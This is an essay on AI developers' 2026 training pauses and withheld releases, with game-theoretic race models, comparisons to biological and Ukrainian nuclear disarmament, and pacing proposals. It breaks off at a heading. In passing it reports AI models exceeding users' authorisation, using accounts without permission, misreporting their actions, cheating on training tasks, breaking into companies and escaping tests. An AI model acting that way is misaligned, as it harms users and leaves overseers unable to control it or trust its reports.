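OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the release. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised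 or report properly on what it had done.

OpenAI lost less by cancelling Astra than it might seem. The company can train the model's base further and use it in later models, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). The day after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price.

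### How much of this was restraint?

One test is whether a developer that cared only about its own profits would also have held back. In all the 2026 cases, the developer got some benefit from holding back.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What the developer stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Changes to training tasks, and most new product features | About a month for the tasks, and until early summer for most teams | Models that cheat less, and better protection against theft |
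| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Fewer break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Less risk of another attack on an outside company |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Six to eleven days | Secure research systems while regulators were asking questions |
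| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | Permanently, though a successor came 50 days later | No blame for a model that exceeded its users' permission |

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like an ordinary business decision. Few companies would want to sell a product that used customers' accounts without permission and then gave a misleading report of what it had done. OpenAI was also telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that week that it was investigating AI companies. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and such a delay protects a company's reputation as well as its customers.

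Anthropic's spring slowdown and OpenAI's delay to its largest training run are more plausible examples of restraint. No customer had complained about Anthropic's practice tasks, and a developer in a hurry could have fixed them gradually while its engineers kept building new features. OpenAI waited while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. But a cautious company that wasn't worried about catastrophe might have done either, so these cases don't show that a developer will accept a large loss to protect everyone else.

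### What rivals and customers did next

OpenAI released products with little interruption. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents two models that came out on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the second pause. The company's list of releases shows GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, while the pause was still in force, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A company can start selling a finished model while training of the next one is paused, so customers may never notice a pause of a week or two.

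In November the three largest American developers released new flagships within ten days of each other. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three Google Gemini models to between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its new flagship arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after that planned release. Anthropic had a newer flagship than OpenAI for eight days.

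That advantage didn't last. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of long professional tasks, at 5 per cent of the cost, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that its pauses didn't leave it far behind. Both companies also cut their flagship prices by a fifth that month, to the same level. Price competition would have reduced what OpenAI earned from each customer even without the pauses.

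Investors weren't deterred either. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after disclosing its training pauses. Buyers knew the company was willing to stop training for a few weeks, but they had no reason to expect it to stop for a year.

Neither of OpenAI's pauses seems to have led another developer to stop. Anthropic's summer pause overlapped with the first, but Anthropic was responding to incidents involving its own models. Rivals also had little chance to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their summer pauses publicly only after much of the paused work had resumed. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was still under way, but waited until 23 October to say that training had restarted on 1 October. A rival that had stopped in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements could have spent three weeks paused alone. Developers that hold back only if others do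 would need to learn about pauses much sooner, especially when they end.

### Why a longer pause could turn out differently

Neither company went bankrupt, but that is weak evidence that pausing is safe. The two companies' slowdowns add up to about three months. Even if each month had carried a 5 per cent chance of ruin, as in the earlier example, there would have been an 86 per cent chance that both survived (0.95³). Anthropic's cash reserves are better evidence that it can get through a few weeks without training. A follower that needs new investment every few months might not manage it, and none of these cases involved such a company.

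The companies also chose what to pause, and when. They kept selling their existing models, and OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving work to its new secure systems. A developer that stopped because of a danger it couldn't fix would have much less control over the timing. Its existing models would go out of date, and neither its lenders nor its staff would know when it meant to start again.

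Most of these pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms slow down before any accident. Waiting for an incident works only if the first serious one is small enough to recover from. OpenAI and Anthropic could apologise to the organisations their models had broken into and repair the flaws, but a developer that lost control of a much more capable system might not be able to do the same.

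The six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November will be a better test of how others respond, because rivals can decide whether to match it while it lasts. Anthropic's new shareholders can also sell if they think the company is giving up too much.

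## Checking the estimate against states that gave up weapons

States that give up weapons risk conquest, unlike the AI companies that paused in 2026, so their history is a better guide to the harm a rival can do to those who refuse to race. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, although the Soviet Union did not do the same, and suffered no visible harm. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia has since invaded it twice.

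### America gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He didn't make any of this depend on what the Soviet Union did.

A six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. But they added little to the power of a country that could already destroy any attacker with nuclear weapons. Nixon also kept chemical weapons. His order, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, stated that the chemical programme's purpose was to deter chemical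 attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

Biological weapons were relatively cheap and might be very valuable to a poor country without nuclear weapons. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile states would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this reading, Nixon wanted other governments to believe that biological weapons weren't worth the effort, although the field trials suggested they were. He was also facing criticism at home and abroad for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

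The United States therefore lost very little by holding back alone. Unlike in Grace's arms race, its payoffs from holding back and from racing were probably close when a rival raced. Holding back may even have been the better choice, since an American arsenal gave other countries a reason to build their own.

### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

Nixon (1969) also backed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, but he wanted to ensure it had the necessary safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it. The treaty banned countries from developing or stockpiling the weapons but didn't provide for routine inspections.

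The Soviet government secretly kept and expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with these weapons, and there is no sign that it used them to win concessions. A government can't easily threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. If the two countries had gone to war, the United States might have suffered badly for misjudging its rival, so two decades without an attack show only that the risk was tolerable.

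The case is poor evidence that a rival will copy unilateral restraint, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Nixon's example may have done more to discourage smaller countries. More than 180 states have now joined the convention, but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have built biological weapons.

### Who controlled the warheads in Ukraine

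When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. The arsenal included 1,240 warheads on long-range missiles and 2,883 tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Ukraine's parliament had already declared in July 1990 that the country intended to become a non-nuclear state. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) traces this partly to the Chernobyl disaster. Ukrainian politicians also thought the country couldn't become fully independent while Moscow ran a nuclear force on its soil.

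Under agreements made in December 1991, the leaders of the four former Soviet republics with nuclear weapons had to decide jointly on any launch, using a special telephone line. But only Yeltsin and the commander of the joint forces had authority to launch, and Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree allowing himself to act without consulting the others. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, worried that Russia might launch missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. In 1992 he arranged to exchange codes with the general in charge of the missiles. That arrangement seems to have relied entirely on the general's loyalty, because Ukraine had no technical means of blocking a launch.

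Russia had removed all the tactical weapons by July 1992. Ukraine then claimed to be the rightful owner of the remaining warheads, mainly so that it could demand money and security guarantees for giving them up.

### What keeping them would have cost

Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine could have gained control of launches within 6 to 18 months. The country had a large missile industry and had built some of the missiles. But some of the weapons did not suit a state whose likely enemy was next door.

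| Weapon | Number in Ukraine | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-24 missile | 46, with 10 warheads each | Built in Ukraine, and fairly new | Couldn't hit anything nearer than 2,700 km, which ruled out European Russia |
| SS-19 missile | 130, with 6 warheads each | Tested at about 1,000 km, roughly the distance to Moscow | Toxic fuel, and a service life ending in 1998 |
| Long-range bombers | 44, with 1,068 cruise missiles | Weaker safeguards against unauthorised use, and reportedly in Ukrainian hands | Needed the loyalty of the troops guarding the warheads |

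Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, thought that Ukraine could build a makeshift deterrent at fairly low initial cost. Maintaining it would have been harder, because Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor make new warheads. In 1993, its space agency estimated that an enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a new control and guidance system for the SS-24s would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected to spend another $400 to $500 million a year on reprocessing the nuclear material once the warheads reached the end of their lives, in five to ten years.

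Even if Ukraine had paid for reprocessing every year from 1994 to 2014, the two items would have cost only $11 to $13 billion. If a major war would cost the country $500 billion, not counting deaths, spending $13 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of war by at least 2.6 percentage points. In hindsight that looks like a bargain, but a government in a severe economic crisis had little money to spare for preventing a war that might be decades away.

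The estimates also leave out the rocket troops, an early-warning system and the political consequences, which Ukrainian diplomats expected to include sanctions and isolation. Russia supplied the fuel for nuclear power stations that provided about 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy, so it could have done serious damage without using military force.

### Whether the weapons would have deterred Russia

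In 1993, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine couldn't defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons, and that no country would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He wrongly predicted that Ukraine would inevitably keep its arsenal, but was right that it wouldn't get a meaningful guarantee. When members of Ukraine's parliament received a translation of his article and a reply by Steven Miller of Harvard, they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's.

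Many Ukrainians now think disarming was a blunder. The Kyiv Independent calls it a fatal mistake and cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear capability in five to seven years. That is much longer than the 6 to 18 months, presumably because it covers more than gaining control of the existing missiles.

The usual reply is that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up. King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* argues this, pointing out that Moscow held the codes and Ukraine couldn't launch the missiles. This is compatible with the more optimistic estimates, because Ukraine might have been able to fire the missiles after a year or two of work, even though it couldn't in 1991.

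Mariana Budjeryn accepts that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons with some effort, but thinks it was right to disarm. She told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so Ukraine could have threatened places like Vladivostok but not the targets that would matter most to Russia. This objection works for the SS-24s but seems too strong for the SS-19s, which her own earlier paper with Sinovets describes as better suited to threatening those targets. It doesn't apply to the bombers.

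A stronger objection is that Russia would have had good reason to strike or sabotage the project in the months before Ukraine gained control of the weapons, when Ukraine would have been openly building a deterrent it didn't yet have. Katzke and Futerman fear the same kind of preventive attack on a state close to superintelligence. To judge whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons, one would have to weigh the added risk of an early war against any protection they gave later, and nobody has good numbers for either.

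Two other former Soviet republics, Belarus and Kazakhstan, offer a rough comparison. They also gave up the warheads on their territory and received similar assurances, and Russia hasn't invaded either, though Belarus has stayed closely tied to Moscow. Disarming alone evidently doesn't lead to invasion. The warheads in Ukraine also didn't stop Russia from making claims on it. In May 1992, while the long-range missiles were still in their silos, the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal.

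Ukraine's leaders don't seem to have carefully compared keeping their nuclear weapons with giving them up. Sinovets and Budjeryn find that the leaders hardly considered the weapons as a deterrent. A foreign ministry memo from February 1993 put deterrence last among the benefits of keeping them, after prestige and bargaining power. Nobody asked the army's general staff to work out how Ukraine could take control of the weapons. The decision to disarm is therefore weak evidence that disarming was the better choice, even given what people knew then.

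### What Ukraine got in return

On 5 December 1994, Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. In the text, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994), the three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it joined a nuclear state in attacking them or their allies.

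The remaining clauses, which covered what would happen if something went wrong, were weak. The three powers would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". The four countries would consult on any other question about the commitments. Neither Britain nor the United States promised to fight for Ukraine, or to punish a country that broke its word. The English title refers to "assurances", while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for "guarantees".

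Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations as payment for the uranium in the warheads. Budjeryn considers the whole deal fair, though she says Ukraine's negotiators knew they hadn't got the security guarantees they wanted. Most of the clauses repeated promises the three powers had already made elsewhere.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes both as egregious breaches of Russia's commitments. The four countries were supposed to consult in Paris on 5 March 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was in the city but didn't attend. His British and American counterparts issued a statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty. The United States later sent Ukraine weapons, but Budjeryn complains in Giacomo's interview that it never presented them as fulfilling the memorandum.

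### Why the outcomes differed

The United States could give up biological weapons without being sure that the Soviet Union would do the same, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders broke the biological weapons treaty for two decades, but they still had to fear American nuclear retaliation if they used what they had built. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, it was still trying to create an army out of the Soviet units there. If Russia broke its promises, Ukraine would have to rely on conventional forces and whatever help other countries chose to send.

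The assurances mattered more to Ukraine for the same reason. A promise from the likely attacker is worthless in the one situation where the victim needs it. A promise from a third country can help, but only if it commits that country to make sacrifices. Yuriy Kostenko, a former minister who had argued for delaying disarmament, maintained even after 2014 that Ukraine's mistake was accepting too little money and too weak a commitment, rather than disarmament itself. On his view, better terms might have made disarmament reasonable.

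What each country gave up is harder to compare. Biological weapons added almost nothing to America's security. The warheads could have added a lot to Ukraine's, but only after it had spent time and money and risked an early attack. An estimate of what a state loses by giving up AI should likewise separate what AI can do for the state now from what it might do after several more years of investment.

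If the United States or China left the AI race, its position would resemble America's in 1969 as long as the other country's AI couldn't disable its nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could disable them. If they are right, the resemblance would end once the rival built superintelligence. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a dependable ally would be closer to Ukraine's position from the start.

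### Where the comparison with AI fails

Biological weapons and nuclear warheads produce no income in peacetime. When the United States gave up its biological weapons, it no longer had to pay for them, and Ukraine could accept power-station fuel as reasonable compensation for its warheads. A state that abstains from frontier AI also gives up income, so rivals would have to offer far more compensation, and the pressure to restart would be stronger.

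AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile force. Ukraine's 176 long-range missiles sat in fixed silos, whereas an AI developer's strength depends on its software and staff as well as its chips. This makes AI more like biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed behind a civilian front. A state that stopped developing AI would struggle to tell whether its rival had stopped too, or how far it was falling behind.

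A small AI programme may not protect a state in the way a small nuclear arsenal can. Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile commander and one of the few people in Ukraine who spoke of deterrence, thought the 46 SS-24 missiles would be enough to deter any aggressor, even though Russia had thousands of warheads. If the developer with the best AI can defeat all the others, a state with the second-best AI has no such protection.

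An AI accident could also reach further than a weapons accident. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk killed people who lived or worked near the plant and endangered no one in the United States, whereas a shared AI catastrophe would reach even countries that had left the race. A state with a strong nuclear deterrent could abstain without much fear of conquest and still be destroyed by a rival's accident, because the threat of retaliation can't deter mistakes, though staying in the race might not protect it either.

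## Choosing a form of restraint that costs less

An AI developer can hold back in ways it can later reverse, whereas Ukraine couldn't easily have taken its warheads back. Most of these options require giving up much less than leaving the race would, though they also remove less danger.

| Form of restraint | What it costs | What it signals | How a rival can exploit it | How its failure would show |
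|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright exit | The business, or a state's chance of winning | Sincerity, since it is too expensive to fake | Hire the staff and buy the computing power | The others go no slower |
| Time-limited pause | Weeks or months of progress | Willingness to bear a loss, if rivals can check it | Use the time to catch up or pull ahead | It ends with no rival pausing and the safety problem unsolved |
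| Slowing while in the lead | Part of the lead | Little, since a slow leader may just be having technical trouble | Draw level, then race | The rival catches up and keeps going |
| Withholding release but not research | Sales of one model | Very little, since outsiders can't see the research | Take the customers | An accident inside the company |
| Conditional pledge | Nothing until a rival accepts | Little until someone acts on it | Pretend to comply | Everyone has pledged and nobody has slowed |
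| Asking government to bind everyone | Lobbying now, and freedom later if it works | Little, since a firm can ask while racing | Support the idea and lobby against the details | Years pass without a law |

Withholding a model from release is attractive because the developer keeps its technical lead. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a model can do damage before it is released. About 95 per cent of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July ran on an internal research model, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Private research also adds to the hidden capability that rivals have to worry about.

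### How a conditional pledge changes the choice

In the more dangerous version of the race modelled by Abraham and colleagues, a country needs to be 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it holds back unconditionally itself. If the rival holds back, the country's payoff is 70 for holding back and 62 for racing. If the rival races, the payoffs are 38 and 50.

Suppose it promises instead to hold back only as long as its rival does, and to race as soon as it detects a breach. If detection takes a quarter of the race, and the harm is proportional to the time lost, a betrayed country gets

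0.25 × 38 + 0.75 × 50 = 47.

With the pledge, the country risks losing 3 points instead of 12. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, pledging is better than racing from the start when 8*q* is greater than 3(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 27 per cent. The country has to decide whether its rival is at least that likely to keep its word. The rival has a reason to do so, because it gets 70 points if it holds back and 62 if it doesn't.

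In the less dangerous version, mutual restraint is still worth 70 but racing alone is worth 76. Each country would therefore break its pledge if nobody could detect or punish the breach, even if it were certain of its rival's honesty. A conditional pledge thus does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement.

Retaliation can enforce restraint if it comes soon enough. Each side gets 64 when both race, so a breach that stays hidden for a fraction *f* of the race is worth 64 + 12*f*. That is less than the 70 from mutual restraint if the rival notices before the race is half over.

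Even in the more dangerous version, a pledge is weak evidence that a country will hold back. A country that intends to race has a reason to make the same promise, because it would get 62 instead of 50 if its rival held back. Someone also has to hold back first, since companies with policies like Anthropic's current one could wait for each other forever. A company could end the wait, with limited losses, by trying a short pause of the kind Irving defends.

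Agreeing in advance on what triggers a pause would also help. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work, and all would resume only once they met agreed safety conditions. In one version, a single auditor tests every company's models. Rivals would then learn of a pause in time to join it, which did not happen in the summer of 2026.

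### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Assisting a rival should cost less than closing down, since the staff and computing power stay in use and the two companies can negotiate how to share the proceeds. It could also reduce the risk more than most exits would, because under the charter OpenAI would step aside when it is the runner-up. In the three-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the runner-up's departure cut the risk from 70 to 20 per cent.

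The promise is weaker because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. In a tight race, it can always say it expects to finish first. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, and its flagship release in November 2026 showed that it was still competing with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the promise.

### What would change the payoffs

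A developer that can't rely on trust can try to change what everyone stands to gain. The table applies several changes to the less dangerous version of the race, where mutual restraint is worth 70. The last column shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same without a conditional pledge.

| Change | Value of racing alone | Loss from holding back against a racer | Confidence needed |
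|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 12 | No amount is enough |
| The winner gives the loser 20 | 68 | 4 | 67% |
| Careful work becomes almost as fast as hasty work (*x* = 0.45) | 67 | 3 | 50% |
| Racers expect a penalty of 10 | 66 | 2 | 33% |
| Racers expect a penalty of 15 | 61 | None (a gain of 3) | None |
| Hasty AI becomes half as dangerous (*c* = 3) | 79 | 12 | No amount is enough |

**Sharing the winner's gains** turns the game into a stag hunt if the winner hands over more than 15 of its 100 points, but the winner might refuse to hand them over. Companies could sign contracts or hold shares in each other, and a court could enforce either. A state that had just built a decisive weapon could ignore its promise, so its rival would want some of the benefits before the race ended.

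If safety research lets a careful developer keep up with a hasty one, the careful developer gives up less by holding back. Research that makes hasty development less deadly reduces the total danger, but it also weakens the main reason for restraint. In the table, halving the shared cost moves the race further from a stag hunt.

Fudenberg and Koh model the first kind of progress. They find that if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the safety threshold, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Research alone may therefore leave developers racing because each expects the others to.

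Only the larger penalty makes holding back the best choice when a rival is certain to race. The table lists expected penalties, so a penalty of 15 could be a fine of 30 with a 50% chance of being caught. A regulator that catches fewer cheats has to punish them more severely, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay a fine. Blocking a model's release or training may be more effective.

Outside evaluators and checks on computing use shorten the time a breach stays hidden, which makes conditional pledges safer and penalties more likely, but they don't change these payoffs by themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks should work well for superintelligence because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Arms inspections have historically succeeded under those conditions.

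That may describe a secret government project, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell their most advanced models to ordinary businesses. Inspectors could count a company's chips and measure its electricity use, but they would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers. Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but it reveals a breach only after some of the training is complete, and a developer could hide its best model from the testers.

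### What the proposals of 2026 would do

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees, called for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

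He made that remark in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma because any laboratory would be worse off if it stopped alone. But that is also true of a stag hunt. Tools for checking on each other might be enough if the companies would prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone. Otherwise, they also need penalties, which the letter's wording leaves open.

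Amodei's plan is more specific. As Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, it has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators about the same access as an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

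Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, hosting evaluators. This is a sensible place to start because evaluators cost little compared with a slowdown, rivals can't easily exploit their presence, and they make later promises easier to check. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that training of the next model hadn't started early.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects one company's example to spread through a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes a rival's payoffs, but it probably works better for adding evaluators than for slowing down, because slowing down hurts a company far more than losing a few recruits. Amodei admits that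 the method is most powerful for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place.

The second essay also proposes a law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
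- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety.

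Amodei prefers the thresholds to limits on computing power but doesn't suggest values for them, and those values would largely determine how much the law slowed anyone down. He also says self-regulation isn't enough, since a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public.

The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to much less. Six companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, use an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models. None of its four commitments requires a company to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,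 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord could still help a later pacing agreement if the auditors' reports gave companies reliable information about each other.

### What had happened by December

Anthropic had gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave six employees of the non-profit METR office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, as CNA reports in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and some details of how its models work. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

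Other evaluators get less access than METR, which alone has the highest of the three levels described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, but Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way of paying for them.

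Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the arrangement, and UA.News still described this as a promise a month later. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the laboratories were doing some good by giving evaluators access, but weren't providing the full employee-like access they had promised. He blames the cost and inconvenience of protecting trade secrets. OpenAI's quick promise is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top, but the shortfall in access suggests that companies are more willing to copy an announcement than to put it into practice.

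Anthropic had also begun to slow itself down. It delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan, says that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

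Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It wants the law to make everyone wait four to six times as long. A company that expected its rivals to copy it voluntarily would have less reason to ask for a law, so the difference roughly indicates how much additional restraint Anthropic thinks it can't maintain alone.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news, to $98.85 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost the company little, or that a law would protect it from competitors.

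The second and third steps had barely started. The United States had agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two countries learn about accidents but doesn't limit either of them. No law bound American companies to a common pace. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* argues that the new Democratic majority in Congress makes such a law more likely, but President Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

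### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits.

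A company that pauses on its own avoids this problem, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. A public pledge to slow down if named competitors do the same is less safe. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its rival to collude by describing a conditional pricing plan on a call with analysts. The pledge could look similar, although its purpose would be different. Companies that obey a law setting a common pace don't need an agreement. The objection is therefore a reason to involve the government early rather than rely on private deals.

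### Who gains from a slower pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. It also questions METR's independence, because Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, co-founded one of METR's funders.

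Amodei answers that the law would cover only frontier companies, wouldn't shield them from lawsuits and would let states impose stricter rules. This protects companies that stay small, but a start-up would face the full costs once it reached the frontier. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, but having to match it could bankrupt a newcomer.

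The effect on competition also depends on how the law slows companies down. If every company had to slow by the same proportion, the leader would keep its place. Capability thresholds would help followers more, because they could keep advancing while the leader waited at the threshold for safety work to catch up. One test of whether Anthropic wants protection from its rivals is therefore whether it supports thresholds low enough to stop its own next model.

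### Rivals abroad

A law that binds American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to pausing without China, and that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

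According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay to the whole American frontier would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. A delay that long would outlast the lead unless Chinese developers depended heavily on copying American models. On Gan's highest estimate of copying, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last 12 to 24 months after a halt.

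Amodei wants to hold talks with China while keeping controls on chip exports. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but they may also convince China that the United States is trying to win instead of seeking mutual restraint. If the lead is still too short, the United States could slow down for a year or two only if China agreed or if it were willing to let China catch up.

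## Judging a refusal that loses on the usual calculation

A developer may have no treaty to rely on, no regulator to restrain its rivals and no lead to spare. In the less dangerous version of the race modelled by Abraham and colleagues, where the shared cost is 6, such a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 70 | 52 |
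| **Race** | 76 | 64 |

Holding back loses 6 points against a careful rival and 12 against a racing one. Some philosophers would still call it rational in certain cases. If the rival thinks the same way, it may make the same choice, which leaves only two realistic outcomes: 70 if both hold back and 64 if both race. Or the person choosing may care more about having no part in a catastrophe than about winning or even staying alive.

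### Rivals who think alike

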